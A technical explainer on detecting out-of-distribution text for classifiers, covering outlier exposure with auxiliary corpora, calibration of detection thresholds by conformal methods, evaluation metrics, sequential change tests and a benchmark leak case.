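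The added term evens out all the probabilities, so a score that uses all of them can work better than MSP. On an image classifier with 365 classes, scoring with the cross-entropy in square brackets lowered the false alarm rate at 95% recall from 28% to 20%. As with entropy, choosing this score over MSP makes no difference when there are only two labels.

### Small classifiers trained on Wikipedia sentences

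The text experiments used GRUs, small recurrent networks that read a text word by word. Hendrycks and colleagues trained them normally for five epochs, then for two more with the outlier term added to the loss. Their outlier text was WikiText-2, about two million words of Wikipedia articles, which they split into sentences and filtered for quality. They measured false alarms at 90% recall, a more lenient test than the usual 95%.

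| In-distribution text | False alarms at 90% recall, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC questions | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Each figure is an average over ten outlier sets that the classifiers never saw in training. Five appeared in earlier tests: SNLI sentences, IMDB film reviews, Multi30K captions, WMT16 translation sentences and Yelp reviews. The other five are the parts of the English Web Treebank: answers from a question site, emails, newsgroup posts, reviews and weblogs. None of the ten comes from Wikipedia, so the classifiers had learned to detect more than encyclopaedia text.

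However, the classifiers may have learned cues that had little to do with content. The newsgroup classifier's false alarm rate for the Treebank's newsgroup posts fell from 41.7% to 1.8%, although its training data also consisted of newsgroup posts. Differences in length and formatting could explain part of the drop. The SST classifier's rate for IMDB reviews fell from 83.1% to 32.6%, but SST also consists of film reviews, so flagging IMDB reviews may discard many correct labels.

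The GRUs were also weak detectors before outlier training. BERT Base later did almost as well on SST-2 without outlier training as the GRUs did with it (88.1% against 89.3%), although the two studies' outlier sets only partly overlapped. Outlier training should therefore help a pretrained transformer less.

### Wikipedia sentences and unsupported requests

Larson and colleagues tried Wikipedia text on a harder problem, detecting the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150. They trained a binary classifier to decide whether a query was in scope before a second classifier chose its intent. They had 250 genuine out-of-scope training queries and 15,000 in-scope ones. To balance the two groups, they either cut the in-scope queries to 1,000 or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope group.

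| Model | Out-of-scope queries caught, fewer supported queries | Caught, Wikipedia sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 22.7% | 31.4% |
| Support vector machine | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| Convolutional network | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| Small network on ready-made sentence embeddings | 52.8% | 32.4% |
| BERT | 46.5% | 40.4% |

Adding Wikipedia text helped the three models without a pretrained sentence encoder and hurt the two that had one. The comparison is confounded, because cutting the supported queries also changes what the model learns about them. But about 98% of the enlarged out-of-scope group came from Wikipedia, so a model could do well in training by separating encyclopaedic prose from requests. Learning that distinction doesn't help with test queries such as "create a contact labeled mom", which looks just like a supported request.

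BERT did better in two other set-ups that didn't use Wikipedia. The probability threshold described earlier caught 52% of out-of-scope queries, and training an extra "out of scope" label on the 250 genuine queries raised that to 59.2%. For near outliers, a few hundred real examples helped more than thousands of irrelevant ones.

### Controlling confidence on familiar text

Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers can also affect its predictions for familiar text. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore use two added terms:

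loss = −log p_y(x) + λ₁(A − C)² + λ₂ Σ |1/K − pₖ(x′)|

Here A is the classifier's accuracy and C is its average top probability, both measured on the training data. If accuracy is 0.90 and average confidence is 0.98, the squared gap is 0.0064, and training reduces it. The last term again pushes outlier predictions towards an even split, but does so by directly adding up how far each label's probability is from an even share. With two labels, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a sum of 0.98, and an even split gives zero.

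With the same recurrent networks and auxiliary corpus, the average false alarm rate at 90% recall fell from 4.9% to 0.6% on 20 Newsgroups and from 27.3% to 17.9% on SST, but barely changed on TREC. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the two weights for each classifier using the other two training datasets as outliers, which kept the ten test sets unseen.

The improvement on SST was uneven. The false alarm rate for photograph captions fell from 33.0% to 5.1%, but the rate for Yelp reviews rose from 11.3% to 15.6%. The rate for weblogs apparently rose from 17.2% to 36.7%, but all three measures reported for weblogs match those for the Treebank's reviews, so one set may be a copying error. In the image experiments, the outlier term alone lowered accuracy on ten classes from 94.7% to 92.7%, and adding the confidence term raised it to 93.9%.

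### Mixing known intents to make harder outliers

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, gave BERT an extra label for unknown intents and trained it on two sorts of artificial outlier. One was a pool of about half a million sentences from SQuAD 2.0 (a question-answering dataset), Yelp and IMDB. The other consisted of mixtures of known intents, made by combining the hidden representations of two training requests:

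h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂

The two requests have different intents, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If their vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2), a θ of 0.5 gives (1, 1), halfway between them. No text corresponds to that point, but the classifier can still learn to treat it as unknown.

The experiments on CLINC150 treated a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known and tested on the remaining intents and the dataset's out-of-scope queries. The table gives F1 scores for the unknown class.

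| Share of intents known | Public sentences only | Mixtures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

Public sentences helped little on their own, which agrees with Larson and colleagues' result for Wikipedia, but they added five or six points when combined with mixtures. Their source hardly mattered in that combination, since replacing them with banking requests or programming questions changed overall accuracy by about one point at most.

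A mixture with a θ of 0.95 is nearly the same as a supported request, but it is still labeled unknown in training. On Banking77, accuracy dropped sharply when Zhan and colleagues raised the number of mixtures in each training batch from the default of 400 to 5,000. They suspect that some of the extra mixtures fell inside known classes.

Using an extra label also goes against the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that classifiers with a reject class detected outliers less well than classifiers trained to spread their probability across the known classes when given outliers. The extra label may have worked here because the mixtures supply outliers close to the in-distribution text, which a general corpus lacks.

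### Damaged sentences instead of a corpus

Outliers can also come from damaged training texts. *NoiER*, by Jang and Lukasiewicz, deletes words, shuffles them or replaces them with random ones, and trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on the damaged texts. These texts keep the vocabulary and approximate form of the originals, so the classifier can't distinguish them by topic or source.

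This raised BERT's AUROC from 58.1% to 80.4% with fake-news headlines as in-distribution text and tweets about COVID-19 as outliers. The gain was smaller with AG News headlines, from about 76% to 80.6%. The best kind of damage varied in tests on DistilBERT. Replacing words worked best for AG News (93.6%) but reached only 70.6% on the tweets, where deleting words reached 95.0%. A builder without test outliers has no obvious way to choose among the three kinds of damage, so using all three is the safer default.

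In Hendrycks and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, adding noise to training images did not teach a classifier to detect other outliers. Damaged sentences may work better because they stay closer to real input, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### C4 and distance scores

Outlier training also works with distances. In the version of AP-OOD that learns from outliers, Hofmann and colleagues convert a text's squared distance D into *e* to the power −D, which they treat as the probability that the text is in-distribution. Training penalises large distances for in-distribution texts and small ones for auxiliary texts. Before weighting, an auxiliary text adds 2.35 to the loss if D is 0.1, but only 0.05 if D is 3.

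The auxiliary corpus was C4, a large filtered collection of web pages. For the BBC news summariser described earlier, training on 10,000 C4 texts lowered the average miss rate from 4.7% to 0.1%. A much simpler method, a classifier that separates in-distribution vectors from C4 vectors, reached 1.0%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the auxiliary text rather than the choice of detector.

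These results need some caution, because the test outliers included articles from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and 38 news publications. C4 comes from a general crawl of the web, so it could contain pages from the same sites or some of the same articles. The experiments also used a summariser, so they don't show how much C4 would help a text classifier.

The same study shows what can happen when the auxiliary text doesn't suit the outliers. For the English–French translation model, the auxiliary corpus was ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. These are miss rates for AP-OOD on the encoder's vectors.

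| Outlier text | Without auxiliary training | With ParaCrawl |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Film subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Medical text | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Legal text | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Mean of eight sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

Average performance improved greatly, but the detector got worse at catching medical and legal text, so an operator who cared most about medical text would have done better without the auxiliary corpus. Hofmann and colleagues warn that this corpus shapes the boundary a detector learns, and that the boundary may fit poorly when real outliers differ from the corpus.

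### What Wikipedia and BookCorpus contain

Wikipedia is mostly edited, third-person exposition, full of names, dates and places. Researchers can use it to test whether a detector flags reference text that a user has pasted into a form, but it contains few of the complaints, requests and first-person opinions that many classifiers receive.

BookCorpus contains self-published books from the website Smashwords. It includes only free books of more than 20,000 words, about 2% of what Smashwords offered in 2014. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the original files and found that 26% of the books were romance, 14% were fantasy, and 5% were vampire stories, which had a separate category. Outliers from BookCorpus therefore mainly test a detector on popular fiction and include almost no nonfiction.

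BookCorpus has 11,038 book files but at most 7,185 different books, and nearly all the repeated files are exact copies. In a random split into equal training and test halves, about 37% of the test files would have a copy in the training half. The books also share boilerplate. One sentence asking readers who hadn't bought the book to buy their own copy appears 788 times.

BookCorpus no longer has an official public version. A 2020 replacement, BookCorpusOpen, contains 17,868 books with a different balance of genres, so results on the two aren't directly comparable. Many of the original books carry notices forbidding redistribution, and some include their authors' email addresses. Bandy and Vincent advise caution in using the corpus for any task.

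Few published experiments appear to use BookCorpus as outlier text for a classifier. The closest evidence comes from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. When Hendrycks and colleagues used it instead of WikiText-2 as outlier text to train the SST classifier, the mean AUROC was 90.1% instead of 89.3%. Books can evidently work as outlier text, and using them instead of Wikipedia made little difference in this experiment.

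The variety of the outlier text probably matters more than which corpus it comes from. In one set of image tests, detection improved clearly when the auxiliary set grew from 10 classes to 30, but hardly at all beyond 50. For text, this suggests taking a few sentences from each of many books.

### Text the encoder has already seen

BERT's pretraining data consisted of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus. Both are outlier text for a film-review classifier built on BERT, because neither resembles the labelled reviews. But the encoder was already trained on them, so it may represent their sentences better than sentences it has not seen.

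The effect of pretraining on Wikipedia depends on the detection score. Mahalanobis distance compares a text with the in-distribution reviews, so a Wikipedia sentence can still lie far from them. A score based on how well a pretrained language model predicts the words is more likely to be affected, since the model may assign Wikipedia sentences high probability because it trained on them. With MSP, detection could become easier or harder, depending on how the sentence's features affect the logits.

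Results on Wikipedia or BookCorpus don't show how well a detector handles text that is new to both the classifier and its encoder, such as server logs or recent slang. Private documents and text written after the encoder's pretraining are better tests. Unfamiliar text is harder to find for large language models, because their developers often keep the training data secret. The data also covers so much that Hofmann and colleagues list finding suitable outliers as an open challenge.

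### Length, formatting and genre

Whole corpora often differ in ways, such as length, that a detector can pick up without representing what the text is about. Suppose three requests to a voice assistant have 6, 8 and 9 words, and three outlier passages have 7, 60 and 90. The outlier is longer than the request in seven of the nine possible pairs, so word count alone gives an AUROC of 78%. Anyone building a real test set can calculate the same baseline for it. If the detector barely beats that baseline, the test provides little evidence about whether the detector responds to content.

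Formatting can reveal the source just as easily. CLINC150 queries are all lower case and have no final punctuation, so a full stop is enough to distinguish an unedited Wikipedia sentence from them. WikiText-2 puts spaces around punctuation and replaces rare words with a placeholder, and BookCorpus splits contractions into two words.

These cues can spoil training as well as testing. Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure worked significantly better on text when they processed the auxiliary corpus to resemble the in-distribution text. Without that step, a network can minimize the outlier term in the loss by learning a superficial cue, and then fail to detect outliers that lack it. For a character-level language model, they converted WikiText-2 to lower case and removed every character that didn't occur in the in-distribution text.

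Confidence scores can fail to detect even obvious differences between texts. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained BERT to classify the sentiment of COVID-19 tweets averaging 42 tokens, then gave it headlines averaging 10 or 17. Length alone would probably have separated many of the headlines from the tweets, but MSP had an AUROC of 41%, worse than guessing. Four other pretrained models scored between 41% and 42%.

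Far corpora are therefore useful as a minimum test. A detector that misses Wikipedia paragraphs has a serious fault, but one that catches them may be relying on length, formatting, genre or topic. An unsupported request from a real user often matches supported requests in all four and differs only in what the user wants.

### Assembling an outlier set

No single corpus covers all these cases. Baran and colleagues tested eight detectors that need no outlier data and concluded that existing methods weren't yet sensitive enough to catch every kind of shift. Anyone building a detector needs several sets of outliers and should keep the results for each separate, so that good results on an easy set don't hide a failure on a hard one.

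1. Take passages from two or three far corpora, such as Wikipedia, fiction and web pages. Match their length, capitalisation and punctuation to the in-distribution text. Keep at least one of these sources entirely for testing.

2. Hold out some classes, retrain the classifier without them and use their texts as near outliers, like the HuffPost business articles described earlier. Repeat the test with different classes held out, because one may be much easier to detect than another. Larson and colleagues also point out that held-out classes tend to form a few coherent groups, whereas real out-of-scope queries are more varied.

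3. Add text for the same task from another domain, such as restaurant reviews for a film-review classifier. Label a sample to check how often the classifier is wrong on the texts that the detector flags.

4. Collect real requests that the system couldn't handle. Logs of rejected requests are a good start, but they contain only what the current detector caught. A random sample of accepted requests will reveal some that it missed. Someone who knows the supported classes has to check every example, since many rejected requests will turn out to be in scope.

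5. Treat outliers written by a language model with care. A detector may flag them for their style alone, as with the reworded banking requests in the SCOPE tests. Having the same model reword some in-distribution texts provides a fair comparison.

6. Remove exact and near duplicates before dividing the data, then divide it by source. All the text from one book, author or crowdsourcing prompt should go to the same side. Search the auxiliary corpus for text that belongs to a supported class as well, because outlier training would otherwise teach the classifier to be unsure about its own subject.

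## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A builder uses the outlier sets described above only at the end of the procedure. Before that, the builder needs separate sets of in-distribution text for fitting the detector, calibrating its threshold and measuring its false alarms.

### Dividing the in-distribution text

Texts used to fit any part of the detector, such as by training the classifier, computing the class means or choosing a layer, make poor calibration data because their scores are too low. With a nearest-neighbour score, for example, each training text is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. A threshold based on these scores would flag far more new in-distribution text than the builder intended.

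In the SCOPE experiments (June 2026), Li and colleagues used 70% of the in-distribution text for fitting, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They used 70% of their example outliers to fit the readout and 30% to choose the layer. They did not use the test outliers for fitting, calibration or choosing the layer.

### From a budget to a threshold

The false alarm budget is the largest share of ordinary text that the operator can tolerate flagging, which depends on what happens to flagged text. If a service receives 20,000 messages a day and its reviewers can check 400, a budget above 2% would allow more false alarms than they can check, even if no outliers arrived. A 5% budget would probably be acceptable for a chatbot that only asks the user to rephrase.

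Split-conformal calibration converts the budget into a threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a rule that works with any outlier score:

1. Score n calibration texts that played no part in fitting.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − ε, where ε is the budget, and round up. The score at that position is the threshold.
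4. Flag any new text that scores above it.

With 199 calibration texts and a 5% false-alarm budget, the threshold is the 190th score in ascending order, because 200 × 0.95 = 190. A new text from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/200, or 5%. The rule needs at least 19 calibration texts for a 5% budget and 99 for a 1% budget. With fewer, the threshold's position would be past the last score.

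SCOPE uses the same kind of calibration, but Li and colleagues give a slightly looser bound of ε + 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of calibration texts. For a 5% budget and 199 texts, the bound is 5.5%. This extra half point is enough for the bound to hold even if a builder uses the ordinary 95th percentile without the correction in step 3.

### How far one calibration set can mislead

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this average may not satisfy someone who has only one set. The true rate varies across calibration sets according to a known distribution, which is Beta(10, 190) for 199 texts and a 5% budget. About 46% of such sets lead to a true rate above 5%, and nine in ten lead to a rate between roughly 3% and 8%. With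 1,000 texts, that range narrows to 4% to 6%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 texts for most purposes.

A stricter threshold makes the true false-alarm rate more likely to stay within 5%. If the builder uses the 194th of the 199 scores instead of the 190th, it does so for about 94% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 3%, but the detector will usually catch fewer outliers. Bates and colleagues derive corrections that hold for all thresholds at once, so a builder can compare several thresholds without losing the guarantee.

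In SCOPE's tests with a 5% limit on false alarms, the measured rate ranged from 1.1% on CLINC150's travel requests to 8.6% on its banking requests. Small calibration and test sets could explain much of that spread.

### When the bound applies

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration texts and the new text could swap places without changing any probabilities. A change in how people write breaks that assumption, and the reworded banking requests described earlier are an extreme case.

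If traffic changes slowly, the operator can recalibrate on recent messages or give them more weight, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. But recent traffic may contain outliers. If outliers make up 2% of recent traffic and the budget is 1%, even a perfect score would miss half of them, because the threshold would fall at the outliers' median score. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring messages and remove the real outliers before recalibrating.

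An overall false alarm rate of 5% can also hide large differences between groups. If 90% of messages are short and have a rate of 3%, while the other 10% are long and have a rate of 23%, the overall rate is still 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calibrating each group separately when the group is known from the input. The groups could be languages, message lengths or predicted labels, but each needs enough calibration texts of its own.

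The bound doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch outliers. A detector that scored texts at random would also meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would catch only 5% of outliers.

### Measuring how much outlier text the detector catches

After setting the threshold, the builder runs the detector on the in-distribution test texts and each outlier corpus, and records the share flagged in each. The builder must use the same threshold for all of them. Published FAR95 figures instead use a separate threshold for each outlier corpus, set to catch 95% of its texts.

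For the RoBERTa film-review classifier tested by Hendrycks and colleagues, FAR95 was 22% on newsgroup posts and 65% on translation sentences. These results require different thresholds. The threshold that catches 95% of the newsgroup posts catches a smaller share of the translation sentences, but the published figures don't show how much smaller.

A detector can also have a high AUROC yet miss almost all outliers at the chosen threshold. In one SCOPE analysis, with newsgroup posts as in-distribution text and inference sentences as outliers, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84%. At a threshold set to flag 5% of in-distribution texts, it caught essentially none of the outliers. This can happen when outliers score above most in-distribution texts but below the top 5%.

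Small test sets add uncertainty. If a detector catches 70 of 100 outliers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) adjusts published results for chance variation in the in-distribution sample. On a standard image benchmark, a correction with 99% confidence lowered AUROC by roughly one or two points, while the leading methods on such benchmarks often differ by a fraction of a point. The correction doesn't cover chance variation in the outlier sample.

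### The two meanings of FPR95

Many papers report "FPR95", the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. In the outlier exposure experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the FAR95 used here, the share of ordinary text flagged. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the miss rate used in earlier sections, the share of outliers accepted.

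The two readings can rank detectors in opposite orders. In the earlier example with 1,000 film reviews and 100 outliers, detector A ranked 90 of the outliers above every review and the other ten much lower, while detector B ranked all 100 outliers just below the top 100 reviews.

| Detector | FPR95 with outliers as positive | FPR95 with reviews as positive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% of reviews flagged | 10% of outliers missed |
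| B | 10% of reviews flagged | 100% of outliers missed |

Detector B misses every outlier under the second reading because accepting 95% of reviews puts the threshold among the top 100 reviews, above all the outliers. Before comparing figures from two papers, a reader should check which class each paper treats as positive. AUROC doesn't require this check, since it stays the same when the classes and the direction of the score are both reversed.

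### When outliers are rare

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are outliers. Its detector catches 95% of outliers and has a false alarm rate of 33%, the average for BERT Base in the film-review tests. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 outliers and 32,670 of the 99,000 ordinary messages. Only 950 of the 33,620 flagged messages, or 2.8%, are outliers.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a text example in which a classifier scores comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. With false alarms limited to 10% of non-toxic comments, it catches 70% of the toxic ones. If 1% of 100,000 comments were toxic, there would be 700 correct alarms and up to 9,900 false ones. For half of the alarms to be right at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1%, and lowering it usually means catching fewer outliers.

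The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) reflects how common outliers are in the test set. The outlier exposure experiments had one outlier for every five ordinary texts. At that ratio, 37% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct. A detector with a good AUPR in those tests could still have very poor precision in real traffic if outliers are much rarer there.

Another approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged messages that are false alarms. Each message first gets a p-value, calculated by adding one to the number of calibration texts that score at least as high, then dividing by n + 1, where n is the total number of calibration texts. If 3 of 199 calibration texts score that high, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02.

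The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of a batch of m messages. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms among flagged messages, and flags the k messages with the smallest p-values. The p-values depend on one another because they are computed from the same calibration set. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, if the calibration scores happen to be low, all the p-values will be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the average share of false alarms at or below q.

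However, it can't make a weak detector precise without losing outliers. With q at 10%, it can flag 1,000 of the 100,000 messages only if the thousandth smallest p-value is at most 0.001. A p-value that low requires at least 999 calibration texts and a message that scores higher than about 99.9% of ordinary text.

### A sequential test for a stream of traffic

A single alarm is weak evidence when most alarms are false, but a run of alarms can show that the traffic as a whole has changed. SCOPE includes a test for this. It keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1 and changes with every message:

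- If the detector flags the message, multiply the value by p₁/b.
- If it accepts the message, multiply the value by (1 − p₁)/(1 − b).

Here b is the bound on false alarms, and p₁ is a higher rejection rate chosen in advance, which Li and colleagues set to 0.30. With b at 0.055, each flagged message multiplies the value by 5.45 and each accepted one by 0.74. The test signals a change when the value reaches 100. At the start of a stream, three flagged messages in a row are enough to reach it.

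If the detector flags 5.5% of messages, the average multiplier is 0.055 × 5.45 + 0.945 × 0.74, or about 1. The value therefore does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This holds however often the operator checks, so the operator doesn't need to fix the length of the test in advance.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on five random splits of the data and shuffled each test stream 20 times. The table shows the average share of messages flagged and the share of streams in which the test signaled a change. The linear readout is the detector trained on example outliers.

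| In-distribution text | Test stream | Readout: flagged | Readout: change declared | Mahalanobis: flagged | Mahalanobis: change declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | Translation sentences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Inference sentences | 40% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Supported banking requests | Unsupported banking requests | 4% | 1% | 18% | 76% |
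| Supported banking requests | The same kinds of request, reworded | 13% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Film-review sentences | More film-review sentences | 6% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

The evidence value tends to grow only if the detector flags more than about 15% of messages. This fits the results for unsupported banking requests. Although Mahalanobis distance flagged only 18% of them, the test usually detected a change. With the readout, which flagged 4%, it almost never did. A smaller p₁ would make the test more sensitive to weak shifts but slower to detect obvious ones.

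An operator has to read some messages after the test declares a change, because the service may still be able to handle them, as it could handle all of the reworded requests.

The 1% guarantee also depends on the calibration set. Pooled tests can become invalid when many texts share one calibration set, as Bates and colleagues show for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. With three times as many test texts as calibration texts, the method's chance of wrongly finding outliers rises from a nominal 5% to 20.5%. SCOPE's test is less affected, but it assumes that the detector's true false alarm rate is within the bound. If the calibration set happens to produce a true rate of 8%, the test's chance of wrongly declaring a change could be as high as about 5%.

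A long run of accepted messages can also delay the test. After 100 in a row, the evidence value is so small that it takes 21 consecutive flagged messages to raise it to 100. An operator could restart the test each day, but each restart adds another chance of a false result. Li and colleagues used shuffled test data and left live traffic, which can change over time, to future work.

### A benchmark whose outliers were familiar

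An AUROC well below 50% can point to a mistake in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes such a case. The data were scanned business documents, and the classifier was LayoutLMv3, a transformer that uses both the words on a page and their layout. The detector switched off random sets of attention heads (components of a transformer layer), measured how the hidden representation changed, and scored those changes with Mahalanobis distance.

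The benchmark labeled memos as outliers to make the test hard, since memos resemble the other documents. But the classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's mean and covariance were computed from data that included them. The detector therefore correctly gave memos low outlier scores, which the benchmark counted as failures.

Balachandran then removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier. The table gives average AUROCs over five runs.

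| Role of memos | Detector under study | Mahalanobis on embeddings | Nearest neighbours on embeddings | Linear classifier with outlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data and labelled outliers | 32.6% | 55.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| Removed from training | 91.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 98.5% |

The last column is a diagnostic and can't be used as a detector, because it relies on labelled outliers. It shows whether the vectors contain enough information to separate memos from the other documents. Balachandran also kept the original classifier and used advertisements, which it had never seen, as the outliers. The detector's AUROC was then 93.6%, which further supports the explanation.

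The proposed diagnostic for such a leak uses vectors that the builder has already saved. It raises suspicion when two conditions hold:

- A linear classifier trained to separate the supposed outliers from in-distribution text has an AUROC of at least 95%.
- The better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, fitted without outlier labels, has an AUROC below 65%.

A class from the training data tends to meet both conditions. Training has separated it from the other classes, so a linear classifier can easily identify it, but its examples also helped define what the detector treats as normal. An unseen class that is hard to detect is usually harder for the linear classifier to identify too.

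Balachandran tested the rule on image classifiers with 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean splits. The rule flagged 18 of the leaks and one of the clean splits. The two leaks it missed involved pictures of cats, which were far enough from the other training images to look somewhat unusual anyway. The clean split it flagged was an unusually hard pair of datasets with similar content. All 52 cases came from four trained models, so these rates are less certain than they would be with 52 independent cases.

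A more reliable follow-up check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's fitting data, refit the detector without retraining the classifier, and compare the scores. In the image tests, the better unsupervised AUROC was 25–78% with the class included and 81–100% without it. Counting how many of a suspect example's nearest neighbours come from other classes didn't help. This count distinguished leaks from clean splits with an AUROC of only 52%, because the leaked classes formed their own clusters.

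The rule was less successful on the memo leak, the case that inspired it. With the document classifier's ordinary embeddings, it caught the leak in only two of five runs, although the leak was obvious in the measurements from the detector under study. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that a split is clean.

The evidence for text is also thinner. Balachandran trained 15 RoBERTa classifiers on 20 Newsgroups, each with one of three groups removed, and presents them as a replication in a second domain. The reported results cover only these clean splits and include no score for a leaked newsgroup for comparison. In these results, the rule raised no false alarm on any of the three groups, including one on Mac hardware that stayed hard to detect.

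Refitting the detector is enough to find a leak, but the resulting score probably overstates performance on new classes, because the encoder has already learned to separate the removed class from the others. The final test still requires retraining the classifier without that class and keeping the class out of the data used to fit and calibrate the detector.

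## Why a classifier is confident on unfamiliar text

Suppose a film-review classifier's hidden representation has two coordinates. The first, s, is higher the more favourable the wording. The second, b, is higher the more the text resembles a reference book. Favourable reviews cluster around s = 1.5 and unfavourable ones around s = −1.5. Both clusters have an average b of 0, and each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster. The head computes the logits (s, −s). It gives b no weight because b doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of review.

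A typical favourable review at (1.5, 0) has logits of 1.5 and −1.5, so its probability of being positive is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 0.953. Suppose the classifier is then given the thesaurus entry "Superb: excellent, magnificent, marvellous, splendid." Neither label is right, because the entry expresses no opinion. Its vocabulary puts it at s = 2.5 and its form at b = 8. Its logits are 2.5 and −2.5, so the classifier labels it positive with a probability of 0.993. Only about 16% of film reviews get a higher probability, so an MSP threshold that flagged the entry would also flag about 84% of film reviews.

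Mahalanobis distance easily detects the entry, whose squared distance from the nearest class mean is (2.5 − 1.5)² + 8² = 65. About 95% of reviews have a squared distance below 6. But if the encoder doesn't compute b, the entry's squared distance is only 1, and both scores miss it, since about 30% of ordinary reviews lie farther than that from the nearest mean.

### Probabilities that compare only the known classes

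A classifier's probabilities are conditional on the text belonging to one of its classes. An ideal classifier follows Bayes' rule, p(k | x) = p(x | k) p(k) / Σ p(x | j) p(j), where p(x | k) is the probability that class k produces the text x. Suppose the thesaurus entry would appear once in 10⁴⁰ positive film reviews and once in 10⁴³ negative ones. Both probabilities are practically zero, but the first is a thousand times the second, so if the classes are equally common, the probability of "positive" is 0.999.

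Arora, Huang and He apply the same rule to background features in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They treat a text's semantic features φₛ and background features φ_b as independent, and assume that background features have the same distribution in every class. With ∝ meaning "proportional to", the probability of label y is then:

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) p(φₛ | y) p(y) ∝ p(φₛ | y) p(y)

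The background term cancels because it has the same value for every label. For example, suppose a text's semantic features have a likelihood of 0.02 in positive reviews and 0.001 in negative ones. If its background features have a likelihood of 0.5 in both classes, the products are 0.01 and 0.0005, and the probability of "positive" is 0.952. If the background features instead have a likelihood of one in a million in both classes, the products are far smaller, but the probability is still 0.952.

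Arora and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 200 features. The two classes had different averages on the semantic features but the same average on the background features, so the best possible classifier gave the background features zero weight. Shifting more of the background features helped a detector that measured how probable each data point was, but never helped MSP. When the outliers differed in their semantic features instead, MSP generally did better than the other detector.

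Large language models that choose from a list of labels can show the same overconfidence. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, four models chose among six diagnoses for accounts of unrelated complaints, such as migraine. The entropy of their label probabilities was only 1.0 to 2.1 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for an even split among six labels. An entropy of 1.0 bit is equivalent to an even split between two diagnoses.

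### Confidence and perplexity on 14 dataset pairs

The derivation describes an ideal classifier. A real one may also respond to background features, for instance if they happened to go with one label in the training data. Arora and colleagues therefore compared MSP on real text with a score that depends on every word. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the in-distribution text, and separately fine-tuned GPT-2, an early generative language model of similar size, to predict that text word by word. The second model supplies the perplexity of a new text with T tokens:

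perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if each token were a choice among four equally likely ones. A high perplexity marks the text as an outlier. The score has to average over the tokens, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. With IMDB reviews as in-distribution text and SST-2 sentences as outliers, a score that used the total had an AUROC near 0%, because the long reviews looked more like outliers than the short sentences did.

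The last column of the table shows how the classifier's accuracy on the outliers differed from its accuracy on in-distribution text, in percentage points.

| In-distribution text | Outlier text | MSP | Perplexity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost news, 5 classes | The other 36 classes | 78.9% | 60.2% | no correct label |
| DBPedia articles, 4 classes | The other 10 classes | 88.8% | 75.4% | no correct label |
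| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2% | 97.9% | −1.8 |
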